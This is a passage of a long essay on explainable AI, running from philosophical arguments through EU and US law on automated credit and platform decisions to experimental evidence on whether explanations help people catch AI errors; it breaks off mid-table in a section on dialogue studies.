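Several philosophers doubt that organisations need to explain an AI system if it is accurate enough. Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine has long relied on treatments whose workings nobody understood. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone worked out its mechanism. He argues that choosing an explainable system harms patients if an opaque one detects more disease.

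Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma hold that a doctor can be justified in trusting an opaque system because it is reliable. For them, reliability depends not only on test scores but also on how people specified, tested and maintained the system, and on whether experts think its output is a sound basis for the decision. A program that inferred criminality from faces would fail this standard however well it scored. Maya Krishnan adds that an organisation can find discrimination by comparing outcomes across groups, without understanding the model. This works well for a regulator, who can demand the figures, but Nadia can't make the comparison because she knows only about her own refusal.

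Buijsman (2026) argues in *Accuracy is not all you need!* that even if only outcomes matter, as these critics hold, a model's accuracy is different from the accuracy of the decisions people make with it. In one experiment he cites, people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive, with advice from a system that was right 86 per cent of the time. They were right in 53.9 per cent of cases, against 55.5 per cent for a group without the advice. When they disagreed with the system, they kept their own answer 72 per cent of the time. In another experiment, professional recruiters did worse and put in less effort with a system that was 85 per cent accurate than with one that was 75 per cent accurate.

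Buijsman also argues that explanations help people correct mistakes after a decision. Someone can accept all the facts in her file and still dispute the reasoning, but only if she knows what it was. Developers who know why a system failed can try to repair that particular fault. Buijsman admits that this may be partly wishful thinking, because developers often have few ways to change a neural network other than retraining it.

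These arguments show that accuracy isn't enough, but not that explanations supply what is missing. Buijsman concedes that common explanation methods did little to improve people's performance in most experiments. Because participants were also no better at predicting the system's outputs, he concludes that the methods didn't give them real understanding and that the benefits of such understanding remain largely untested. He may be right, but this reply makes his position hard to refute, since its defenders could always say that an explanation that didn't help wasn't a proper one.

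In lending, relying on accuracy alone has a simpler problem, because the bank never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. It can check the model's predictions for the borrowers it accepted, but not for applicants it refused, such as Nadia.

Other philosophers would require explanations even if these didn't change outcomes. Kate Vredenburgh argues that people need explanations to look after their own interests, both when they plan ahead and when they seek redress. Seth Lazar argues that power exercised through AI systems can't be legitimate in a democracy without explanations. Buijsman accepts such reasons too, but thinks publishing a system's goals, error rates and biases would already address some of them. Such disclosures let people object to the system as a whole but don't help someone challenge a particular decision.

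Still, he would allow an opaque system in high-stakes work if people can explain the final decision without referring to the system. He describes an insurer whose system pays high-scoring claims automatically and sends the rest to an employee, who assesses them without any AI assistance. An employee therefore makes every rejection and can give reasons for it. Nadia's bank could do the same by approving low-risk applicants automatically and hiding everyone else's scores from its officers.

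That would be an improvement, but the officers would know that the model had not approved any of the applicants they saw, and that alone might make them suspicious. Applicants might also want to know why they had to wait for a human when others didn't. Buijsman accepts that if an opaque system still gave better results despite these difficulties, the argument from outcomes would give no reason to reject it.

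### The law in December 2026

Legislators have required explanations even though this dispute continues. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs the use of personal data, its AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risks, and its Platform Work Directive covers people who work through apps. The United States has older rules for lenders and a growing number of state laws. Nadia's loan is in pounds, but the comparison below covers the law that would apply if she had been refused in the EU or the United States, because Britain has rewritten its own version of the GDPR's rules on automated decisions.

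| Law | Who must explain to whom | What they must explain | What the recipient can do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | The organisation behind a solely automated decision, to the person affected | How it used her data to reach the result | Ask for human intervention, contest the decision, complain to the data protection authority or go to court |
| AI Act, Articles 13, 14 and 26 | Developer to deployer | How to interpret and oversee the system | Override the output or stop the system |
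| AI Act, Article 86 | Deployer to the person affected | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Complain to the authority that enforces the Act |
| Platform Work Directive, Article 11 | Platform to worker | Reasons for a decision that an automated system took or supported | Discuss it with a contact person, demand a review, obtain correction or compensation |
| US federal credit law | Lender to applicant | The principal reasons for refusal | Dispute a credit report, or sue if the lender breaks the rules |
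| Colorado, from January 2027 | Deployer to consumer | The decision and the system's role in it | Have personal data corrected and ask for human review |

### European data protection law

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. A lender may make such a decision if a contract requires it, the applicant explicitly consents, or a law allows it. When the lender relies on a contract or consent, it must let the applicant obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved". One of the regulation's introductory recitals also mentions an explanation of the decision, but recitals aren't binding. For years lawyers disagreed about whether the articles created a right to an explanation.

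The GDPR's rules on decisions based "solely" on automated processing can apply to a company that only supplies a score. In the *SCHUFA* case, which the Court of Justice of the EU decided in December 2023, a lender had refused someone a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA disclosed the applicant's score and outlined its method, but withheld the inputs and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that the lender had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Otherwise, the agency would not have to explain the score, and the lender would not have the information to explain it.

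The ruling makes it harder for a supplier and its customer to keep sending an applicant to each other. The position is less clear when a bank runs its own model and an officer approves every refusal. According to guidance from European data protection authorities, a decision stays within Article 22 if the human involvement is only token, but probably falls outside it if the officer genuinely weighs each case. The applicant then loses her guaranteed right to information about the model's logic, even though the model may still have influenced the decision.

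In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025, the Court set out what the information must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. An Austrian court had already found that Dun & Bradstreet, which produced the assessment, hadn't explained it adequately. But the Vienna city authority responsible for enforcing that ruling refused to act because it thought Dun & Bradstreet had done enough.

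The Court of Justice held that the company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data. Handing over a formula or describing every step of the computation wouldn't be enough. It might be enough to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result, which would resemble the counterfactual explanations that Wachter and colleagues had proposed. A company that invokes trade secrets must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see.

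This partly answers Bordt and colleagues, because a body with no stake in the outcome can compare the company's explanation with what the company withheld. The company still chooses which changes in the data to describe, and few applicants will take a dispute as far as a court. Nadia has a simpler remedy for the missed payments, because the GDPR entitles her to see her data and have errors corrected whether or not a human took part in the decision.

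### The AI Act and its postponement

The AI Act's Annex III lists high-risk uses of AI, including assessing people's creditworthiness and certain uses in hiring and education. Article 13 requires the developer (the "provider" in the Act) to make the system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output, and to supply instructions that cover the system's accuracy and limitations. Article 14 requires the developer to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limitations, guard against overreliance, and override or stop it.

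Article 26 requires the deployer of a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The deployer must keep the system's logs for at least six months and tell people when it uses the system to make or help make decisions about them. Employers must inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work.

All this would help the loan officer more than Nadia, whose right to an explanation comes from Article 86. It covers decisions that a deployer takes on the basis of a high-risk system's output, so the bank can't avoid it by having an officer sign the refusal. To use the right, Nadia must consider that the decision harms her health, safety or fundamental rights, and the decision must affect her legally or in a similarly significant way. The bank then has to explain the system's role and the main elements of the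 decision. Explaining the main elements could mean going beyond the model, since the 20 per cent cutoff is arguably one of them.

But Article 86 doesn't oblige the bank to reconsider. It also applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide a right to an explanation. After *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, it matters mainly for decisions in which a human plays a real role.

The EU amended the Act in July 2026, before most of these duties had begun. The new dates for high-risk systems are 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses such as credit scoring and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026). Articles 13, 14 and 26 therefore don't yet bind Nadia's bank or its supplier.

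It is less clear whether Article 86 was also delayed. The European Commission originally proposed delaying only parts of Chapter III, which contains those three articles. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which was due to apply from 2 August 2026. If the final amendment kept that scope, the right to an explanation has formally applied since then. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are in Chapter III. A bank could therefore argue that it has no high-risk system to explain until December 2027. Until a court settles the point, an applicant would be safer relying on the GDPR.

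### Platform workers

The Platform Work Directive gives people who work through apps more than a right to information. When a delivery platform suspends a courier's account, Article 10 requires a human to make the decision. Under Article 11, the platform must give the courier written reasons no later than the day the suspension takes effect. It must also provide a contact person with the competence, training and authority to discuss the facts and reasons behind the suspension.

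The courier can ask for a review, and the platform must reply in writing within two weeks. If the suspension infringed the courier's rights, the platform must correct it within two weeks, or pay compensation if correction is impossible. It must also take steps to prevent similar decisions, which may mean changing the system or no longer using it.

The social-process view would recommend a process much like this one, since the explanation is part of an exchange that can change the result. The main weakness of this process is that the platform reviews its own decision, so a courier who gets a bad answer still needs an outside body to review the decision.

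Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. A directive doesn't normally bind a private company until they do, so a courier in a country that missed the deadline can't yet rely on Article 11 against the platform.

### American credit notices

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender must generally notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If it refuses credit, it must either state its specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. Saying that she failed to reach the qualifying score isn't enough. The official commentary on the regulation advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. It also requires the reasons to describe factors that the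 lender actually considered, which amounts to a limited legal duty of faithfulness.

An American version of Nadia's notice might list a high card balance and recent missed payments. It would tell her less than the SHAP attribution, but she would still see that someone had wrongly recorded missed payments. If the entry came from a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act entitles her to a free copy of the report and lets her dispute the error with the credit bureau, which generally has 30 days to investigate. She can sue a lender that fails to give the required reasons, but the notice rules don't oblige lenders to reconsider her application.

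The commentary also leaves lenders some of the freedom that worried Bordt and colleagues. A lender may select the principal reasons by finding the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for all applicants, or by comparing her with people who only just passed, which can produce a different list. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against her. "Length of residence" is an acceptable reason, even though it doesn't tell her how long would have been enough.

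### Colorado's replacement law

Colorado passed the first comprehensive state AI law in the United States in 2024, then repealed it before it took effect. Its replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. It covers automated tools that "materially influence" decisions about loans, jobs, housing, education, insurance, health care and essential public services. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026) points out that a company can't avoid the law's duties by having a human check each output.

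California's new rules, which start on the same day, cover fewer systems (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). They apply only when a business uses a tool to make a significant decision without meaningful human involvement, but they offer consumers more in those cases. A consumer can find out how the tool processed her information to produce its output, and the business must generally let her opt out or appeal to a person who can overturn the decision.

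A Colorado deployer must give notice before using a covered tool. Within 30 days of an adverse decision, it must also describe the decision and the tool's role in plain language. The consumer can then ask for the tool's name and the kinds and sources of personal data it used. She can also have inaccurate personal data corrected and request a "meaningful human review". The reviewer must have training and the authority to override the decision, must consider the available, relevant primary evidence, and must not default to the system's output. For Nadia, this should mean that the reviewer looks at the actual payment records.

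The statute also limits what she can obtain. She can correct the missed payments but not the 28 per cent estimate, because the right of correction excludes scores and predictions. The company may withhold trade secrets if it tells her that it is doing so. Unlike *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the disclosure rules don't require it to submit them to an authority or court. The company has to offer a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". Under rules the state adopted on 19 November, a company that refuses a review on this ground must support its decision with specific evidence, according to the National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026).

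The statute doesn't expressly require the first disclosure to give reasons for the decision. An interim draft of the rules from October would have required companies to disclose the principal reasons, any score they used and any factor that automatically disqualified the person, according to the National Law Review's *Colorado’s AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026). The statute's omission matters less for loans, because federal law already requires reasons. A lender can use the federal notice for both purposes if it adds the information that Colorado requires.

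The repeal also removed several duties that concerned whole systems. *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026), from the law firm Jones Walker, lists among them the duty of reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, the annual impact assessment, and the duty to report problems to the state attorney general within 90 days. The remaining duties are mostly owed to individual consumers. Nadia may be able to show that her file is wrong, but she can't tell from her own refusal whether the bank treats women worse than men.

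Only the attorney general can enforce the new statute, with fines of up to $20,000 per violation, according to the National Law Review's *Colorado’s SB 26-189* (2026). If a violation can be fixed, the attorney general must usually give the company 60 days to do so before suing, according to Jones Walker. Consumers gain no new right to sue, though they can still bring claims under anti-discrimination law.

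Even the attorney general may have to wait to enforce the statute. xAI, the AI company that Elon Musk founded, challenged the 2024 law in federal court, and an order that both sides agreed to in that case also covers the law's replacement. According to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026), xAI has 28 days from the adoption of the rules to ask the court to block the statute. If the period began on 19 November, it ends on 17 December. The attorney general can't enforce the statute until 14 days after the court rules on that request. Jones Walker describes the order as covering any violation that occurs before then. On that reading, the attorney general couldn't act against a lender that ignored Nadia's request for a review in January, even after enforcement began.

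## Experiments on whether explanations help people catch errors

The AI Act relies on people who understand a system's limitations to override it when it is wrong, and Colorado's law relies on human reviewers not to default to the system's output. Both rest on the assumption that someone with the right information will notice bad advice. Researchers have run many controlled experiments on whether explanations supply that information.

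### The standard test

In the usual experiment, participants make a series of decisions for which the experimenter knows the right answers. An AI system advises them on each one, and some of its advice is wrong. The experimenter randomly assigns participants to see the advice alone or with an explanation, and compares the two groups' decisions.

Many experiments report how often each group gets the right answer, which can be misleading. Suppose Nadia's bank tests its loan officers on 100 past loans and already knows which were repaid. The model's advice is right for 80 loans and wrong for 20. The officers can only approve or refuse, so an officer who rejects wrong advice makes the right decision. The figures below are invented.

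| | Advice alone | Advice with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted, out of 80 | 56 (70%) | 72 (90%) |
| Wrong advice accepted, out of 20 | 10 (50%) | 14 (70%) |
| Errors caught, out of 20 | 10 | 6 |
| Correct decisions, out of 100 | 66 | 78 |

The explanations made the officers 20 percentage points more likely to accept advice, whether it was right or wrong. Their accuracy rose by 12 points, which the bank could call a success, but they caught 6 errors instead of 10. They also got no better at telling good advice from bad, since the gap between the two acceptance rates is 20 points in both columns. The bank would have got 80 decisions right by following the model every time.

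This happens whenever the advice is usually right. If it is right in a share *a* of cases, and an explanation raises acceptance of all advice by Δ, accuracy changes by

*a*Δ − (1 − *a*)Δ = (2*a* − 1)Δ

In the example, that is 0.6 × 20, or 12 points. If *a* is above one half, anything that makes people follow the advice more often will improve their average accuracy, even if it doesn't help them judge whether the advice is correct. To find out whether explanations help people catch errors, experimenters therefore have to report separately what people did when the advice was wrong.

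Some favourable results don't show whether explanations help people catch errors. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* tested participants only on correct advice, a limitation the paper acknowledges. When all the advice is correct, anyone who accepts it is accurate, whether or not they would have caught a mistake.

Asking participants whether an explanation helped is even less reliable. Sokol and Vogt (2024), in *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?*, warn that an explanation can persuade people that they understand a system when they don't. They cite a 1978 experiment in which people asked to jump the queue at a photocopier. They were more likely to succeed if they gave a reason, even an uninformative one such as needing to make copies.

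### House prices and beer reviews

An explanation that shows the whole of a simple model should be the most likely kind to help people catch errors. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, which reports four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments using predictions from a model that added up weighted features. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, but the model used either two features or eight, and only some participants saw its weights.

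People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions, so they had learned something about how it worked. But on ordinary apartments they didn't follow its predictions any more closely than other participants did, though doing so would have made their estimates more accurate.

To test whether people noticed mistakes, the researchers included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it set the price far too high. People who could see the model's weights corrected this price less than people who couldn't. The researchers found the same result when they repeated the experiment with 750 new participants and prices closer to the American average.

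The researchers suspected that the weights gave people so much to read that they overlooked the odd combination of rooms. In the last experiment, some participants also saw a note saying that the apartment was unusual, and seeing the weights put them at almost no disadvantage. Making their own estimates first may also have helped people. In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they knew about the model, and those who later saw the weights corrected its mistakes better than similar participants had in the first two. This evidence is weaker because it compares separate experiments.

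These results challenge Rudin's advice to use models that people can read, but they don't refute it, because the participants were new to the model and had to judge one apartment after another. An auditor with an afternoon to study the weights might well ask why a third bathroom adds so much to the price of a one-bedroom flat. But an organisation can't assume that staff will notice such problems just because the model is on the screen.

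Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that in all the earlier studies that had found benefits from explanations, the AI alone was more accurate than people were, with or without its advice. Explanations could therefore have raised people's accuracy just by making them defer to the AI more.

Bansal and colleagues removed this advantage by choosing questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people working alone. They recruited 1,626 crowd workers, some of whom did not pass the screening. The three tasks were judging whether beer reviews were positive, judging whether book reviews were positive, and answering logic questions from a law school admission test. The comparison group saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence. Other groups also saw an explanation, which was a set of highlighted words or sentences for the reviews and a short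 written argument for the logic questions.

On the beer reviews, people working alone got 82 per cent right and the AI got 84 per cent. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence got 89 per cent, so each was correcting some of the other's mistakes. People who also saw an explanation of the recommended answer got 88 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Explanations produced no significant gain on the other two tasks either.

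These averages combine two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, people who saw an explanation of the recommended answer did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong. Each participant judged 50 beer reviews, and the AI was wrong on only eight of them, so a one-point gain when it was right offsets a loss of about five points when it was wrong.

On the book reviews, however, explanations improved accuracy by 5 per cent when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot the AI's mistakes on these reviews without help, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that seeing obvious errors led participants to rely on it less. If so, the explanations mostly did harm where people needed help catching the AI's mistakes.

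The researchers also tried to prevent overreliance. One version included arguments for the second most likely answer whenever the AI was unsure, and another used explanations that a person had written. Neither improved accuracy significantly, but 70 per cent of people judging beer reviews with both features found the AI's assistance useful, compared with 57 per cent of those who saw only its confidence. The faithfulness objection would lead us to expect this gap between satisfaction and performance. The result isn't evidence against co-construction, because the explanations adapted to the AI's confidence and not to what the participant had understood.

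### Doctors, police officers and fraud analysts

Crowd workers have little reason to know what a good explanation of a beer review looks like, but a doctor who sees that a program relied on the wrong part of an X-ray should be much more likely to notice the problem.

Sarah Jabbour and her colleagues tested whether explanations help people catch AI errors in a study of 457 hospital clinicians in the United States. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. According to Physician's Weekly, each clinician judged two cases without AI, three with predictions from a standard model, and three with predictions from a systematically biased model. About half the clinicians also saw explanations in the form of marked X-ray images.

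Without AI, clinicians' diagnoses were right about 73 per cent of the time, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that standard AI predictions with explanations raised accuracy by 4.4 points, while biased predictions without explanations lowered it by 11.3. When biased predictions came with explanations, accuracy still fell by about nine points, according to AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. That difference of about two points could be due to chance.

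Some of the explanations in this study exposed the fault. They showed the model relying on low bone density in patients over 80, which had nothing to do with the diagnosis, as the University of Michigan points out. The clinicians mostly didn't act on this evidence. They may not have known how to read the markings, or may have assumed that the model had found something they had missed. Either way, this failure is more serious than the one with apartment prices, because the clinicians knew the subject.

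A smaller study of surgeons found no harm from explanations, but little benefit. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes 35 neurosurgeons who each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5 per cent of the time on their own, 87.7 per cent with the AI's prediction, and 88.5 per cent when they also saw an explanation highlighting parts of the image. The last increase wasn't statistically significant, and since the explanations always came last, it might reflect practice. The review rated only eight of its studies, about 16 per cent, as having a low risk of bias, so the medical literature is weaker than its size suggests.

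Police officers seem to judge advice largely by whether they agree with it. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *Just like I thought*, presented 124 Dutch officers with up to three fictional crimes and asked where they would go to cut off the offenders' escape. A simulated AI system recommended one of two places. Earlier interviews with officers had shown which place fitted their professional instincts. After a cash machine robbery, for example, they expected the offenders to head for the motorway. Half the possible recommendations included a one-sentence explanation.

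| Mean trust in the recommendation (1 to 7) | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted officers' instincts | 5.26 | 5.25 |
| Went against them | 4.73 | 4.98 |

The officers trusted advice more when it matched what they already thought, and they were more likely to follow advice they trusted. Explanations made no significant difference to trust. The researchers also tested whether explanations helped when the officers disagreed with the advice. The data didn't support this, though there is a hint of it in the table. With only 294 responses, the study could have missed a small effect.

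Selten and colleagues conclude that officers don't follow AI blindly and may correct some of its faults, but probably not the faults they share. We can't tell from this how often officers catch errors, because neither place was the right answer. An officer who rejected the unexpected recommendation could have been avoiding a mistake or making one. Still, the result makes the loan officer in Nadia's case look like a poor safeguard if her breakdown fits what he already believes.

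Fraud detection is a more realistic test, because analysts routinely review transactions that a model has flagged. In *How Can I Choose an Explainer?* (2021), Jesus and colleagues had professional analysts judge real transactions, first with only the data, then with the model's score as well, and finally with an added explanation from LIME, SHAP or a third method. The analysts were slowest but most accurate with the data alone. Their accuracy fell when they also saw the score, and adding explanations recovered only some of the loss.

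Amarasinghe and colleagues (2022) extended this experiment to resemble the actual job more closely and reached very different conclusions. Sokol and Vogt cite the contrast as a sign that simplified tests can produce misleading results. It also means that we can conclude little from either fraud study alone, even though both used real analysts and real data.

### Pooling the results

Single experiments disagree, so it makes sense to combine them. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It used Hedges' *g*, which measures the gap between two averages in standard deviations, so that researchers can compare tests scored differently.

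People with AI advice did better than people without it, by 0.64, but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23. Neither explanations from the AI nor displays of its confidence made a significant difference to either figure. The authors suggest that researchers spend less effort on these two features.

Whether the person or the AI was better at the task mattered much more. In one set of experiments that used the same design for several tasks, people alone were right about fake hotel reviews 55 per cent of the time, the AI alone 73 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. On pictures of birds, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI alone 73 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to doubt the AI. This is a problem for human oversight, because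 organisations usually buy a system expecting it to outperform their staff.

The finding about explanations is less conclusive than it looks because it compares experiments that used explanations with others that didn't, and those experiments differed in many other ways. The analysis also included too few studies to check whether explanations help with some kinds of AI and not others. And a pooled average can't show the pattern that Bansal and colleagues found, in which explanations lead people to do better when the AI's advice is right and worse when it is wrong.

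The same team has repeated the exercise for generative AI, which writes text or makes images. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and code the studies, which gave them 1,955 results from 420 papers by 26 October 2026. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53. In the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, the combination again did worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.35. This time, however, the gain over people alone was larger in experiments where the AI gave an explanation.

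That is the best recent evidence in favour of explanations, and it deserves some weight because the studies are almost all new. Vaccaro and colleagues call the analysis exploratory and say it doesn't establish causes. Experiments with explanations may have used better models or easier tasks. AI agents extracted the data, so it could also contain coding errors, and the authors checked only 30 papers at each stage. More importantly, the analysis still measures average performance, which can rise while people catch fewer mistakes, as the bank example shows.

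An experiment in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) suggests that this may be happening with language-model explanations. In it, 308 people answered factual questions with help from a language model. Explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, both correct and incorrect. People relied less on the incorrect ones when the answer came with sources or when the explanation contradicted itself. The newest work weakens the claim that explanations do nothing for performance, but it doesn't overturn the older finding about errors.

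### When an answer is cheap to check

The result about sources fits the most promising account of when explanations help. Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argued in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) that an explanation improves decisions only if it lets people verify the advice. Highlighted words in a beer review don't do this, because the reader still has to read the whole review to know whether the verdict is right.

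Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues proposed in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023) that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against what they stand to gain from checking. They tested this in five studies in which 731 people worked with a simulated AI to find the exit from a maze. A large maze is hard to solve, but a route drawn through it is easy to follow, and it is plainly wrong if it crosses a wall. In hard mazes, explanations that made the answer easy to check reduced overreliance. Explanations that were hard to follow reduced it less. People also relied less on wrong advice when more money was at stake.

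In symbols, someone who reasons this way will check the advice when

*q* × *d* × *L* > *c*

where *q* is how likely they think it is that the advice is wrong, *d* is the chance that checking would reveal the error, *L* is what the error would cost them, and *c* is the cost of checking.

Suppose the loan officer thinks one recommendation in ten is wrong, a check would find half the errors, and each error he misses takes him an hour to sort out later. Checking saves him an average of three minutes per application, so he won't spend twenty minutes reading Nadia's whole file. If the explanation points him to the payment record and he can compare the address in a minute, the check is worthwhile. But if the explanation convinces him that only one recommendation in a hundred is wrong, checking saves him an average of 18 seconds, and he will skip even the one-minute check.

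An explanation can therefore make checking easier and still lead people to check less. This would account for much of the evidence. The note about the odd apartment made people more suspicious of that price. The explanations of the beer reviews gave people a reason to agree but no quick way to tell whether they should. The marked X-rays made the fault visible, but a clinician still had to recognise that bone density was irrelevant, so *d* may have stayed low.

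The account has an important limit in lending. Unlike a route through a maze, a sum or a quotation, a prediction about whether Nadia will repay a loan over the next five years can't be checked on the spot. An explanation can make it easy to verify the facts that went into her score, but not the prediction itself. Many of the systems that worry regulators make predictions about people, and for those this approach offers at most a better chance of catching false records.

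It also assumes that people weigh, at least roughly, whether checking the advice is worth the effort. Some participants may follow advice out of habit, or because they think the experimenter wants them to, and making the advice easier to check would do little to change their behavior.

### What the participants lack

The formula also shows why experimental results may not carry over to workplaces. In an experiment, the researcher sets how much time and effort checking takes and the penalty for a mistake. Bansal and colleagues paid people five cents for each correct review, added a bonus for beating the AI, and told them after every review whether they had been right. A loan officer may wait years to learn whether a borrower defaults. He also has other applications waiting, so the time he spends on Nadia's file leaves less for them.

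Errors are also common in these experiments, because researchers need enough of them to measure. In Jabbour's study, half the AI predictions shown to clinicians came from the biased model. Someone who sees one bad recommendation in several hundred has less reason to stay alert, so experiments may overestimate how many errors people catch at work. Liability could have the opposite effect, because a loan officer who might lose his job over a bad loan may check more carefully. But he may also follow the model because nobody will blame him for doing so.

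Researchers have started to measure how responsible overseers feel. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people watch an autonomous delivery drone and step in when it had problems. An AI system blocked the actions it classified as unsafe, leaving each participant with six, four, two or one. In the last round, every action led to a crash, so that everyone experienced a failure. People left with one action felt less morally responsible for the crash than people left with two or more. They also felt they had known less about the situation and had done less to cause the outcome.

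The study restricted people's choices, and its results suggest that having a real choice matters for feeling responsible. People with two options felt about as responsible as people with six, but participants made better decisions only when the system had left them a single option. Faas and colleagues see this as a dilemma, because the restriction that made the drone safer also removed much of the reason for having a human there. The study didn't test explanations, so it can't show that an explanation would restore the feeling of responsibility. If Nadia's bank lets its officers only confirm a refusal, explaining the refusal to them probably won't make them feel responsible for it.

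These experiments also rarely include the instructions that employers give. *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022) studied judges who used a risk score for defendants and then saw counterfactual explanations of it. After training, all four judges in the second round could summarise what the explanations meant. But the judges had also heard that, although the decision was theirs, nobody could evaluate the tool if they never followed it. One judge took this as a stronger instruction to follow the recommendations than it was. Such a message can encourage judges to follow the tool even when an explanation gives them reason to disagree. Bruijnes, Grimmelikhuijsen and Robeer (2025), in *Explainable AI Is No Silver Bullet*, likewise argue that whether explanations lead to appropriate reliance depends on the person, the task and the organisation.

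People under these pressures are difficult to recruit. *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025), a study of predictive policing, used 12 retired Dutch officers as its expert group. Serving officers were reluctant to take part because of the debate about the AI Act. Retired officers know the work, but they no longer have a superior who might object to what they say.

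Most participants also work alone, so they can't ask a colleague whether the system has made the same mistake before. They usually can't ask questions about the explanation either, though separate experiments on dialogue examine what happens when people can. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe oversight as work that an organisation spreads over several layers. Some people correct single outputs as they appear, others look for patterns across many cases and redesign the system, and compliance staff enforce legal and contractual duties. The standard experiment covers only the correction of single outputs.

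That omission could make explanations look less useful than they are. A participant who noticed that the price model overvalued bathrooms could change only their own estimate. Similarly, if one loan officer in twenty notices that the missed payments belong to somebody else, an experiment will show that explanations almost never help. But if that officer can report the problem, and someone has the authority to change how the bank matches records, one report could lead to corrected files for every affected customer.

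## Experiments on dialogue and on developers who write explanations

Most participants in those experiments received a finished explanation and couldn't reply to it, so the results provide little evidence for or against co-construction. If an explainer and an explainee build an understanding together, people should learn more when they can ask questions, and more still when the explainer checks what they have understood and adjusts. Explanations should also tend to fail when the writer never meets the readers. Researchers have looked for these effects in recorded conversations, in experiments with chatbots, and in explanations that software developers wrote for nurses and patients.

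### Questions between people

In *Explain with, rather than explain to*, Fisher, Rohlfing and colleagues (2025) recorded 20 pairs of adults talking about unfamiliar tools, musical instruments, foods and animals. One person in each pair had watched videos about the objects a day or two earlier and told the other, the explainee, about them for a few minutes with the objects present and a few minutes without. The explainees then judged whether each name they heard matched the picture they saw.

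The explainees asked 29 questions on average, though one asked 9 and another 73. Most questions were about names and facts. People asked nearly three times as many questions about what the objects were for when the objects were in front of them. So explainees help decide what gets explained, as co-construction predicts.

There is much less evidence that the explainees' questions helped them learn. The researchers correlated how often people asked each of six kinds of question, in both settings, with their test scores. Only one of the twelve correlations was significant (0.60). People who asked for names more often while the object was present recognised more names later. The explainees knew that the test would cover names, so keen participants may have both asked more and remembered more. The study also had no group that had to listen without asking questions.

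People may find it hard to question an AI system. Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026) report in *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* that lay users in a pilot test of a planning system often struggled to formulate questions and asked only a narrow range of them. The researchers added a component that suggests questions. This is a sensible fix, but whoever designs the suggestions then influences what users find out.

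### A language model as the explainer

Fichtel, Spliethöver and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Co-Constructive Behavior of Large Language Models in Explanation Dialogues*, tested monitoring and scaffolding directly. Participants chatted for up to 15 minutes with Llama 3.1, an open language model from 2024, about black holes, the sleep cycle or the board game Quarto. In one version, the model's instructions only told it to act as an explainer. In the other, they also defined monitoring and scaffolding and told it to use both.

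The researchers analysed data from 277 people. After the chat, each participant agreed or disagreed with 14 statements about the topic and answered five multiple-choice questions about applying what they had learned.

| | Basic instructions | Instructions to monitor and scaffold |
|---|---|---|
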